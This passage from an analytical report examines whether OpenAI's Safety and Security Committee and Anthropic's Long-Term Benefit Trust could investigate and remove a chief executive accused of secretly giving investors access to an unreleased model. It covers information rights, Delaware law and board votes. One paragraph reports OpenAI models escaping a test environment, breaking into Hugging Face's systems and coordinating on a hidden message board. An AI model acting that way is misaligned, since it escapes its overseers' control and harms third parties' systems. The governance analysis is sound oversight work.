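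But the company's Nominating and Governance Committee learns whom the trustees want before those candidates join. KSL reported that Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do the committee's work. Anthropic is exempt, and so could appoint her, because the Trust's control of a majority of board seats makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

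Suppose the trustees had begun to doubt the chief executive and wanted to fill the empty seat with a former prosecutor. The committee would learn of the plan before the appointment, and its members could object or suggest someone else. As far as outsiders can tell, the trustees could go ahead anyway. Their decision would depend partly on how they understand "consultation", which could mean anything from a courtesy call to an informal search for someone both sides like. The full rules would be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to loops.

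Trustees serve one-year terms, which their fellow trustees can renew without limit. No published rule lets the chief executive remove a trustee or refuse to renew one, so a trustee's position depends mainly on the other trustees. This protects trustees from management better than it protects a dissenting trustee from the rest. If one trustee believed the engineer and the other three did not, the dissenter would need their support for renewal within a year. An advantage of short terms is that the Trust can quietly replace someone who has grown too close to the company.

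Trustees have some closeness to Anthropic's leaders because they advise them as well as choosing directors. Anthropic also announced that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. That work should teach him a good deal about the company, but it also means working with people whose conduct he might later have to judge. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs, when asked for comment, referred all questions to Anthropic. He may just have been cautious with the press because he was new, but his response would not reassure an employee looking for someone to contact without the company's knowledge.

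### What trustees could gain or lose

Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, receive none of its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. They would therefore lose almost no money in a scandal, apart from any loss on an ordinary index fund.

These terms do not stop a trustee from later working for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. There is no sign that Cuéllar treated Anthropic leniently as a trustee. But his move shows other trustees that they could get a senior job there, and one who hoped to would have a reason to stay on good terms with the Amodeis. Regulators often address this problem with a cooling-off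 period, during which former officials may not work for companies they oversaw. Either Anthropic has no such rule for trustees or it made an exception.

Stubbs has a less direct connection. As an adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped its members get access to Claude, Anthropic's model. He left that role about three weeks before joining the Trust, and his successor had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Cuéllar, now an Anthropic executive, also sits on the Harvard Corporation, the highest governing body of the university where Stubbs works. Harvard is very unlikely to punish a senior professor for investigating a chief executive, but a careful investigator would disclose ties like these before starting.

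Charitable donations could create a larger conflict. Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion when the company filed to go public, which would make 5% worth $75 billion. Kahn reported that the fund would donate to philanthropic organisations and might also support people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Shah and Fontaine both run nonprofits, and global health is an obvious cause for a very large donor. Neither organisation is known to have received a gift from the fund or the founders, so the conflict is only a possibility for now.

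A Delaware court considered how much such gifts can matter in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003). Two Stanford professors who had joined the board of Oracle, a software company, investigated insider-trading claims against several directors and recommended dropping the claims. But one of the accused was also a Stanford professor, another was an alumnus who had given the university a lot of money, and a third, the chief executive Larry Ellison, had donated and discussed giving more. The court decided that the investigators had not proved their independence, although they had tenure and none of this money went to them personally.

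The demanding Oracle standard applies when a company asks a court to end a lawsuit on the advice of a special committee, which must then prove its own independence. Trustees do not face that test when they read a complaint, but the court's reasoning about ties to donors would apply to them, since a charity's chief executive has at least as much reason as a tenured professor to care about a major donor. Anthropic could reduce the problem by barring gifts to trustees' employers, or by publicly disclosing the gifts and requiring the trustee concerned to step aside.

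### The directors whom the Trust elects

The trustees' independence does not automatically extend to the directors they choose. In early October 2026, those directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. KSL described Hastings as the lead independent director, a role that at many companies includes chairing meetings without management. He may be the most natural board member for the engineer to approach.

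Anthropic describes only the trustees as having no financial stake, so these directors may have more to lose from a scandal. They also see the chief executive regularly, and in the engineer's case they are among the people he misled. Some directors would be furious, while others might be embarrassed to have missed it and hope for an explanation that made it seem less serious. Directors can also have conflicts of interest from their other work, which loops presumes is why Jay Kreps resigned.

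However, the arrangement protects these directors well in one respect. They do not depend on the chief executive or the founders for their seats, because the Trust elects them and can generally remove them, as Anthropic confirmed in its stock market filing. A director who asked hard questions about the secret accounts would need to keep the confidence of the trustees, who hold no shares in the company. But directors have their own legal duties to the company and cannot simply follow the trustees' instructions. If Hastings examined the logs and believed the chief executive, the trustees could not order him to conclude otherwise, though they could replace him.

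### Whether overseers chosen with management's help can judge management

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of such a board into five questions: what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who its members are, how it makes decisions and whether these are binding, and what resources it has. In legal form, the Trust is further from management than the Committee, because the Trust is a separate entity and the Committee is part of a board on which the chief executive has sat. Well-chosen members can still fail if the body's responsibilities, legal form, decision-making or resources are poorly designed.

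Axon, the company that makes Tasers, set up an ethics board of outside experts who worked part-time and gave advice. In 2022 a majority of them advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon soon announced plans for such drones anyway, and nine members resigned. Most members were independent enough to oppose the company publicly, even though it had created the board, but they had little power beyond advising and resigning.

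This is good evidence that people can oppose a company that helped to choose them. D'Angelo's vote in 2023 is further evidence. Part-time members may find this easier than full-time ones, because they have other careers to rely on if they resign. Bernanke, a Nobel laureate who has run the Federal Reserve, hardly needs a trustee's pay and would damage his reputation by helping to hide a deception. Trustees also have ordinary reasons to consult the company about candidates. For example, its staff may know that a candidate advises a competitor.

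Management can influence a body without pressuring its members. If trustees and directors look for candidates whom the company's leaders respect, they may never consider the people most likely to distrust those leaders. Even if everyone involved acts honestly, they can end up with a group that finds the chief executive believable. Part-time members also form much of their opinion of a company from conversations with its executives. An overseer who once praised the chief executive may prefer a quiet correction to a public inquiry in order to protect their own reputation.

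Even without a financial motive, members could lean the same way because of their commitment to safety. A trustee might think that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, and that dismissing its chief executive would help a less careful company get ahead. A member of OpenAI's Committee might have a similar worry about losing a leader during a dangerous period. The engineer would then have to persuade them that a chief executive who deceives the board is himself a threat to safety. That seems right, but it is harder to see when the deception involves two friends and no visible harm.

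Axon's experts were also judging a proposed product, which is easier than judging a person they knew. Even sympathetic overseers would find it difficult to do nothing about a question of fact when the evidence is good, such as a complete set of logs and the chief executive's own message. The greater risk is at the beginning, when they have a few log entries and a plausible denial and must decide whether to look further. An overseer who likes and trusts the chief executive could reasonably decide that the matter was a misunderstanding, and the engineer might never learn how close the overseers came to opening an inquiry.

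## What they can find out and whether they can investigate

Suppose Kolter or one of the trustees reads the engineer's logs and wants to know more. Kolter's committee and the trust can each ask their company for information, but these requests mostly go to the company's leaders, which is a problem when the chief executive is the suspect. The directors of the company that keeps the logs have the strongest right to the evidence, and neither Kolter nor any of the trustees is a director there.

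An overseer's access can take four forms. In a briefing, executives decide what to tell the overseer. A right to documents lets the overseer compare that account with the records. In a private interview, an employee can say things they would not say in front of a manager. And an overseer who can hire outside lawyers and technical experts at the company's expense does not have to rely on the accused person's staff to search the files.

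| Access | OpenAI's Committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Regular, mostly about the safety of models | Regular |
| Documents | Can require information from the company's leaders | Can request information, which the company may withhold on some grounds |
| Private interviews | Regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, but no known right to see anyone alone | The lawyers who designed the Trust mention no such right |
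| Outside lawyers and experts | No known budget or power to hire them | Can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer |

### Why model evaluations would not expose the chief executive

Much of what the two bodies receive concerns evaluations, which test what a model can do, for example whether it can find flaws in a bank's software. The results don't show who has access to the model. Kolter, despite his expertise, could read every evaluation of the unreleased model and not learn that two investors were using it.

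The evidence about the chief executive is in the access logs, the messages and instructions to staff, the board's papers, and the memory of the colleague who opened the accounts.

An investigator would have to put these records together, because the accusation depends on the dates. If the accounts already existed when the chief executive told the board that nobody outside the company could use the model, the statement was false. If the colleague opened them a week later, the statement may have been true at the time, and the complaint would be that the chief executive secretly made it untrue and never corrected it. That is still serious, but an overseer who confused the two accusations would make it easy for the chief executive to rebut the complaint.

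Records can also disappear, sometimes by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes how the AI agents had been writing to each other on an improvised message board since May. Their activity eventually crashed the service they were using, and OpenAI wiped the message board as a side effect of rebuilding the service.

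Nobody seems to have meant to destroy evidence in that case, but a chief executive could do so deliberately by letting a routine deletion schedule run or having someone close the two accounts. Before anyone asks questions, therefore, someone with authority over the security team needs to order it to keep everything. It is unclear whether the Committee or the Trust could give that order directly.

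### What the Committee can ask for

In 2024, OpenAI promised the Committee regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, as well as briefings from the company's leaders and regular contact with representatives of its safety and security teams. A security employee who already knows Seligman or Nakasone through that contact might find it easier to mention the two accounts. But managers presumably choose the representatives, and OpenAI did not promise that anyone could meet the Committee alone.

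The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, also gives the Committee the right to require reports and information from OpenAI's leaders when it needs them for oversight. In the engineer's case, though, those leaders are the accused and people who report to the accused. They might answer honestly, but the chief executive would almost certainly hear about the request.

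The framework also predates the restructuring. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not reflect the split between the Foundation and Group. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework. Until it does, a reluctant executive could dispute whether the old wording still binds Group, although that argument would make the company look bad.

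Some evidence suggests that OpenAI answers the Committee's questions about models. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company's leaders. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that many other times it had caused delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback.

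But a company that wants to release a model has a strong reason to send the data its overseers are waiting for, and no such reason to hand over messages that incriminate its chief executive. The Committee could perhaps give it one by refusing to approve the next release until it knew who had access to the current models. This would stretch the Committee's usual role, but it could defend the refusal by arguing that secret access is a security problem.

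The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also lets Kolter, as the Committee's chair, attend all meetings of Group's board and its committees. The chair receives everything that Group's board regularly receives, along with anything else it receives about AI safety and security.

These terms help with two of the gaps in how reports are passed on. OpenAI may refer serious misconduct to its Audit Committee, and Kolter can sit in on that committee's meetings. SB 53's quarterly sharing of employees' reports probably excludes Kolter, because he is not a director of Group. But if Group's board receives those reports every quarter, the memorandum should still entitle him to them, as information the board regularly receives. The memorandum grants these rights only to the chair, so it does not help Christiano, the Committee's other observer at Group.

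However, the usefulness of Kolter's right depends on what Group's board has been told. If the chief executive told the board that nobody outside the company could use the model, Kolter would have received the same false assurance. The right would become more useful if one of Group's directors obtained the logs and shared them with the board, because Kolter would be entitled to see them too.

The memorandum also provides for an agreement requiring Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The agreement seems mainly intended to support the Foundation's own work with OpenAI's research, products and employees. But the Foundation could argue that overseeing Group is part of its mission, and ask for a security engineer to extract the access logs.

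On paper this arrangement is unusually strong, because Group cannot settle a dispute by refusing. But the whole Foundation board, including Altman, makes the final decision, not the Committee. The other directors would at least have to exclude him from it.

It is harder to tell whether the Committee can hire its own lawyers. Under the memorandum, California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review certain major transactions, but there is no similar provision for the Committee. Many board committees have this power in their founding documents. The Committee's powers come from a written board decision of 15 September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and Group. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to publish the decision and the relevant parts of the contract.

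The group also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to help oversee Group, although it has hired people for its charitable work. This matters because the Committee's members are part-time. OpenAI has said the Committee will oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, in which around 700 AI agents took part. It isn't public whether anyone told the Committee about the earlier warning signs, or what help it has with the investigation. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because the law requires them to publish little.

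### What the Trust can ask for

Anthropic has to warn the trustees before its board takes what Morley and colleagues describe as key actions that could materially affect the company's business or organisation. Two examples that loops gives from the company's charter are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The warning presumably gives the trustees time to object through the directors they elect.

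This rule would probably not reveal the investors' accounts. Letting someone use a model that stays on the company's own servers is not obviously a transfer. Even if it were, the company would have to send the notice, and a chief executive hiding the accounts from the board would be unlikely to arrange that. The rule might matter more if the chief executive gave the investors a copy of the model. The company's failure to notify the trustees would then be a separate breach, which the trustees could complain about in their own right.

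The trustees' broader right to information looks more promising. According to Morley and colleagues, an agreement with Anthropic lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. A request for the access logs should meet that test, because the trustees decide which directors to elect and keep, and they can hardly do that well without knowing whether the chief executive is deceiving the board.

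But the company may withhold information for certain purposes, such as protecting confidential information about customers or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Producing the logs for two accounts would cost almost nothing, so expense would be a weak reason to refuse. Confidentiality might be a stronger one, particularly if the chief executive described the two investors as customers. The lawyers present these grounds as examples, so there may be others, and they do not explain who decides when the trustees and the company disagree.

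The word "resources" might cover money for an outside law firm, but Morley and colleagues mention neither such a firm nor a right to question employees privately. The trustees also could not simply take charge of an inquiry inside the company, because Anthropic's stock market filing expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A trustee could ask the security team to preserve the logs, but only someone with authority inside the company could order it to.

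Until shortly before Anthropic's listing, outsiders knew little about the Trust's terms beyond the lawyers' description. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October 2026 that the terms were still undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement as one of 33 exhibits to its registration statement (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

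An employee relying on the trustees' powers should read the filed agreement, because the lawyers' account dates from 2023 and Anthropic may have changed the terms since. Morley and colleagues describe the information arrangement as an agreement between the trustees and the company. Rijo lists no separate document of that kind, so it may still be private unless Anthropic included its terms in one of the exhibits. It is also unknown whether the company has ever refused to give the trustees something they asked for.

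### Outside reviewers and what they see

In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the trustees the power to request an external review of one of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The policy also formally requires regular briefings to the Trust. The right to approve the reviewer matters because management could otherwise pick someone likely to be lenient. For four trustees with little background in machine learning, an expert they trust may be more useful than a large pile of technical documents.

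An outside reviewer's conclusions can depend heavily on what the company shows them. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

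Even a reviewer with complete access to the material behind a risk report might never see the engineer's evidence. Their task would be to assess the danger from models, and probably not to find out whether executives had told the board the truth. A review requested by the Trust might cover the investors' accounts if a risk report stated that only employees could use an unreleased model, because the reviewer could reasonably ask for the access logs to check that claim. But they would probably have no reason to ask for the chief executive's messages unless someone told them about the engineer's suspicions.

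### Directors can demand the records themselves

Delaware law, which governs both companies, gives individual directors a stronger right to information than either body has been shown to have. Section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law lets a director examine a corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, even if a majority of the board doesn't agree. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. That would be hard to prove if the director wanted to know whether the chief executive had lied to the board.

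At Anthropic, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have this right. A trustee who received the engineer's logs could therefore ask one of them to demand the rest. At OpenAI, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have it too, if they are still directors of Group.

Kolter and Christiano have a weaker claim to Group's records. They are directors of the Foundation, and the statute lets directors inspect the records of the corporation they serve. They could argue that this includes any records the Foundation can readily get from Group, but the company could dispute that. The rule that keeps Kolter off Group's board makes him more independent of the business, but it also denies him the simplest way to see its files. The Committee would do better to have Seligman make the request.

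The Foundation and the Trust also own stock, and stockholders have a more limited right of inspection. They can demand records to investigate suspected wrongdoing if they have some credible evidence of it, which the engineer's logs might supply. But in 2025 Delaware restricted stockholders mostly to formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers behind board decisions. Those might show what the chief executive told the directors. Stockholders usually couldn't get the access logs and private messages, although a court can order a company to produce more in narrow circumstances.

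Whoever put a director on the board may also be able to get what that director finds. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery said that when a director represents a particular stockholder, that stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. The trustees could try to use this rule to see what Hastings had found. Anthropic might reply that the directors the Trust elects use their own judgement and do not represent the Trust. That would fairly describe their legal duties, so the trustees could not count on winning.

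The same judgment makes an investigation harder if the accused executive is also a director, as Altman and Dario Amodei are. The court held that a company generally cannot hide its lawyers' advice from a director unless the director agreed to this beforehand, the board openly formed a special committee without the director, or the director and the company were already so clearly opposed that the director could not expect to share its lawyers. An investigating board would normally choose a special committee, which can hire its own law firm to interview employees. But the board has to form the committee with the accused director's knowledge, which warns the director about the investigation.

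The directors would therefore be wise to secure the logs and messages before they formed the committee. They might ask an outside firm to copy the records, so that nobody who worked for the chief executive had to do it. A director's right to inspect records does not include a right to make employees talk, so the colleague who opened the accounts might refuse to answer until the board or the special committee told them to cooperate.

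### An internal audit team

All these rights depend on someone already being suspicious. Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), proposes a team that would routinely look for problems. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, and are supposed to be independent of senior managers. Schuett suggests that they could give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

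Such a team could have found the investors' accounts without the engineer. Every month, an auditor could compare the accounts that can use an unreleased model with the list of people who have permission, and ask about any that don't match. The chief executive would find it harder to call this an attack, because the auditor would check every account. The engineer could also take the logs to the team, which would be inside the company but would not report to its managers on the substance of its work. At OpenAI, Kolter could hear the results by attending the audit committee's meetings. Anthropic would have to arrange its own way to share them with the trustees.

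Many large companies already work this way. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. Anthropic and OpenAI could set up such teams without changing who controls either company, so this is one of the easier reforms to adopt.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors are good enough to notice what is wrong. Capture is the most serious problem for a report about a chief executive. Auditors may report their findings to the board but still depend on management for their budget, pay and promotions. The board could reduce this risk by taking charge of hiring, paying and dismissing the head of internal audit.

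The auditors would also need permission to examine the relevant records. A team that only checked whether staff had completed their safety evaluations would miss the accounts. And if the chief executive could add people to the approved list without giving a reason, the investors' names might all be on it, and checking against the list would then find nothing wrong.

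## Whether they can remove or restrain an executive

If the records show that the chief executive lied to the board, the directors of the business itself, not the Committee or the Trust, decide whether he keeps his job. This is true at both companies.

Stockholders cannot easily dismiss an executive without the board. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let a company's stockholders dismiss its officers, because the law leaves such decisions to directors. The Trust and the OpenAI Foundation are both stockholders in Delaware companies, so if either wants to remove the chief executive, it needs directors who are willing to do so.

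Those directors may need less proof than the engineer expects. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts him, without proving misconduct in court. His contract may entitle him to severance pay, but it would rarely let him keep the job. Directors have a duty to inform themselves before they vote, so they would want the complete logs and the colleague's account.

### What stopping a release can and cannot do

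The Committee's clearest power is to delay or halt a model's release. OpenAI first gave it this power "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the Committee could act if the other directors disagreed. The California memorandum removed most of this doubt by giving the power to the Committee itself.

Kolter described the power more modestly, telling O'Brien that the Committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He may have been speaking loosely. But the two formal requests he later testified about met no resistance, so nobody knows what would happen if OpenAI's management refused one.

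He also said the Committee covers the whole range of safety and security issues. His examples included AI agents that leak data, the security of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and the effects of chatbots on mental health. These all concern what models do to people or what outsiders do with models. The Committee wasn't set up to look for executives who misuse a model, though that is arguably a security issue too.

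A halt would do little about the two investors. If OpenAI had planned to release the model next month, stopping the release would keep it from the public but leave the investors' secret accounts open. It might even make the accounts more valuable, because the investors' competitors would wait longer for the same model.

The Committee has even less power over secret use of a model inside the company. If the chief executive used an unreleased model to search employees' messages for whoever had reported him, the Committee would have no release to halt.

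The Committee's power to require changes to safety procedures looks more useful. It could require OpenAI to close every outside account on an unreleased model unless the security team had approved that account, and to have two people approve each new one. This would shut out the investors without anyone first having to decide whether the chief executive had lied. But the staff who carried out the order would still work for him, and he would keep his own access.

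| Measure | Would it stop a public release? | Would it stop the investors? | Would it stop the chief executive's own misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting the release | Yes | No | No |
| Closing unapproved outside accounts | No | Yes | No |
| Cutting off the chief executive's access | No | Only if someone also closes their accounts | Yes, unless someone else uses the model for him |
| Dismissing him | No | Only if someone also closes their accounts | Yes, if the company removes his access at the same time |

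California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send summaries of these assessments to a state agency. The assessments might show that a powerful model was poorly controlled inside the company, but they would not give the Committee or the Trust a way to stop a particular executive from using it.

A halt could still put pressure on Group's directors. If the chief executive had lied to the board, the Committee could refuse to rely on his usual sign-off and hold back new models until someone else made those decisions. That would be reasonable, because the honesty of the person signing off on a model affects how safe the release is. Each week of delay would cost OpenAI money, and the directors would have to explain why they were keeping the chief executive.

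### The votes needed at OpenAI

The most direct way to dismiss an executive is through OpenAI Group's board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still directors, they could propose a dismissal there without the Committee first adopting a formal position.

Under Delaware's default rule, a board acts by a majority vote of the directors present at a valid meeting. A company can set a higher threshold in its charter or bylaws. Private companies don't have to publish their bylaws, so outsiders can't rule out a higher threshold at Group. The table uses the default rule.

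| Decision | Who makes it | Votes needed | Does Altman have a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the matter to the directors | The Committee | Three of five members, if it decides by majority | No |
| Dismiss or suspend the chief executive | Group's board | A majority of the directors present | Yes, unless he recuses himself |
| Remove or replace Group's directors | The Foundation's board | A majority of the directors present | Yes, unless he recuses himself |

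Delaware has no general rule that stops a director from voting on his own dismissal. Altman would be under strong pressure to recuse himself, because a vote to save his own job as chief executive would make the decision easy to attack in court. If he refused to recuse himself, his vote could affect the outcome.

Suppose Group's board has eight directors, including Altman and the three Committee members. If everyone votes, dismissal needs five votes, so the Committee members must persuade two more directors. If Altman recuses himself, dismissal needs four of seven votes, so they must persuade only one more director.

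If Group's board refused, the Foundation could change that board's membership. The Committee has more power on the Foundation's board, because Kolter and Christiano can vote there too. If that board consists of those two and Group's eight directors, the Committee's five members make up exactly half of it. If everyone else opposed them, the vote would tie and they would lose, but they would win five to four if Altman recused himself. With one fewer director on both boards, the five would be a majority even with Altman voting. OpenAI's boards change, so these numbers are only illustrations, but a united Committee could come close to controlling the Foundation.

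The Foundation might not need to find new directors, because it can remove any of Group's existing ones, including Altman. In the example of eight directors, if only the three Committee members favoured dismissal, the Foundation could remove Altman and two of his supporters from Group's board, and the motion would pass three to two. Group's charter might limit such removals. By default, a Delaware stockholder with enough votes can remove directors without giving a reason, unless the board is divided into groups whose terms end in different years.

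Adding new directors would be harder. The agreements with the attorneys general keep Kolter off Group's board, and if the Foundation moved Christiano there, it would probably have to replace him as the second outsider. It could appoint people from outside OpenAI, but they would need time to study the evidence.

The bigger difficulty is that most of the people the Foundation might remove from Group's board also sit on the Foundation's board, so they would be voting on their own removal. Kolter would also have to ask colleagues to remove other colleagues, probably after all of them had heard and accepted the chief executive's explanation. A united Committee might have the votes, but the engineer can't assume it would be united.

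### The vote count at Anthropic

According to Zinner, the Trust has had the right to fill four of the seven board seats since February 2026. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan held three of those seats in early October, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a director for the fourth since. According to loops, the common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to two of the other seats, and the preferred stockholders, mostly investors with special rights, had elected Yasmin Razavi to the third.

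The listing may have changed one of these names. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters story from September 2026, described a draft of the company's stock market filing. In that draft, the three seats outside the Trust's control would go to the two Amodeis and a director Anthropic had not yet named, who could be Razavi or someone new. The founder share now carries the power to fill those three seats.

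The table shows what would happen if the Trust's directors favoured dismissing Dario Amodei and the other three directors opposed it, along with a few variations.

| Directors in office | Who votes | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, with one Trust seat empty | Everyone | 3 | 3 | Tie, so he stays |
| Six | Everyone except the chief executive | 3 | 2 | Dismissed |
| Six | Everyone except the two Amodeis | 3 | 1 | Dismissed |
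| Six, and one Trust-elected director supports him | Everyone except the chief executive | 2 | 3 | He stays |
| Seven, with a supporter of dismissal in the empty seat | Everyone | 4 | 3 | Dismissed |
| Seven, and one Trust-elected director supports him | Everyone except the chief executive | 3 | 3 | Tie, so he stays |

With six directors, the result depends on whether he votes. Delaware courts generally treat close family ties as a reason to doubt a director's independence, so Daniela Amodei would also have good reason to step aside. Because she chairs the board, someone else would then need to run the meeting.

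The third director outside the Trust's control could be even more important. If that person believed the engineer, the motion would pass four to two even if both Amodeis voted against it. The evidence may be more likely to persuade this director than to persuade the chief executive's sister, even though the director would owe their seat to the founders.

As loops explains, Anthropic's charter before the listing gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie if he was a director, unless he had a conflict of interest. He would plainly have one in a vote on his own dismissal. The rule may not have survived in the new charter Anthropic adopted when it listed, but this makes no difference to a dismissal vote. A tied motion fails anyway, and an extra vote from him would only make it fail four to three.

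A tie-break would be more useful to him on motions he wanted to pass. For example, an ally might propose postponing the discussion for a month, and he might argue that scheduling involved no conflict of interest. With three directors on each side, his extra vote would then delay the inquiry. The other directors would have to insist that his conflict covered every decision about the case, including when to hear it.

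An older rule might have been a more serious obstacle. In some earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred stockholders. According to loops, a private agreement listed these decisions, so it isn't known whether dismissing the chief executive was among them. If it was, the Trust's majority of four directors out of seven (57%) would have been too small on its own. The rule was no longer in the charter that loops described in October 2026.

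Unless a company's own rules differ, a Delaware board also needs a majority of its directors present to hold a vote, and empty seats usually count towards the total. A board with seven seats therefore needs four directors present, so Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan could not meet alone and dismiss the chief executive. If the other three directors all stayed away, they could prevent a vote until the Trust filled the vacancy.

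### Replacing reluctant directors

Suppose instead that the trustees believe the engineer but some of the directors they elected do not. The trustees could generally replace those directors, although the wording of Anthropic's stock market filing leaves room for exceptions.

According to Zinner, who cites the company's final prospectus, one of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement that applies after the listing. This may be the vacant seat or one of the other three. If the founders or other executives could refuse approval, they could block the Trust's fourth director, and the Trust could be sure of only three votes. With the fourth seat empty, those three would win if the chief executive recused himself but tie if he voted. If independent directors gave the approval, the requirement would be much less of a problem.

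If the trustees decide about directors by majority vote, as they do about their own successors, a removal would also need the support of three of the four current trustees. Three would still be enough if they filled the fifth seat. In principle, then, three people who own no shares in Anthropic could replace a majority of its board, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive.

The trustees could legally remove a director and elect another on the same day, unless Anthropic's charter requires a slower process. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting, and the Trust holds the only Class T share.

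The trustees would need to remove and replace a director at the same time. The Trust cannot remove the three directors it does not elect, so removing a director it does elect without naming a replacement would only reduce the votes for dismissal. If the trustees removed Narasimhan and left the seat empty, Hastings and Liddell would face three opponents. Even if the chief executive recused himself, the vote would be tied two to two.

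Finding a suitable person is likely to take much longer than signing the papers. The trustees had not filled the vacant seat after five months, though they may have been in no hurry. The search would not be easy in a crisis, because a good candidate would have to be willing to join a board that was fighting one of the industry's best-known executives, and would want to check the evidence first.

A trustee could not join the board for a few weeks, because trustees cannot be directors. The trustees could prepare by keeping a short list of people who had already agreed to serve and passed the usual checks. Filling the vacancy now would help more, because a fourth director who already knew the company could vote on the engineer's evidence within days.

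The trustees would also have to be careful not to ask a replacement director to promise to dismiss the chief executive. A director has to judge the evidence independently, so such a promise would give the chief executive a good argument in court. The trustees could choose someone with experience of misconduct cases and explain why they had lost confidence in the previous director, but they would have to accept that the new director might disagree with them.

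Replacing directors is therefore a slow remedy for a report that nobody has yet investigated. The threat of replacement may work faster, because a director who knows that three trustees have read the logs has a reason to examine them properly. In a clearer case, the Trust might not need to apply any other pressure.

If directors oppose dismissing an executive, the Foundation can remove any of them from Group's board, including the chief executive, while the Trust can change only its own four directors. The Foundation is therefore much stronger on paper. But OpenAI's chief executive sits on the Foundation's board and Anthropic's does not sit on the Trust, so the Trust might find it easier to use the power it has.

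### Whether a dismissed chief executive stays on the board

Dismissing a chief executive does not automatically remove him as a director, because these are separate positions. Some companies have the chief executive agree in advance to resign from the board if he loses his job. Without such an agreement or a rule in the company's charter or bylaws, he could attend the next board meeting, ask to see the company's records and vote on his successor.

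At Anthropic, the Trust could not remove Dario Amodei from the board because it does not elect his seat. His fellow directors could not vote him off either, since Delaware law generally lets only stockholders remove directors. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the founder share determines who holds his seat. His place on the board would therefore depend mostly on the other co-founders.

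Delaware also allows a company to ask the Court of Chancery to remove a director, but only if a court has already convicted the director of a felony or found that he breached his duty of loyalty. The company must then show that removing him is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. A chief executive who had lied about two accounts could stay on the board for years before these conditions were met.

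OpenAI could deal with Altman's seat on Group's board more easily, because the Foundation can remove him from it. The Foundation's bylaws presumably let its other directors decide whether he keeps his seat on the Foundation's own board. That board removed him as a director when it dismissed him as CEO in 2023, though he returned as CEO days later.

A dismissed chief executive who stayed on the board would be a problem for the engineer. The directors would probably keep him out of discussions about the investigation, but he would still meet the people who had given evidence and might learn who made the first report. Before announcing his dismissal, the board should ask him to resign as a director and decide what company information he can see if he refuses.

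### Suspension, loss of access and supervision

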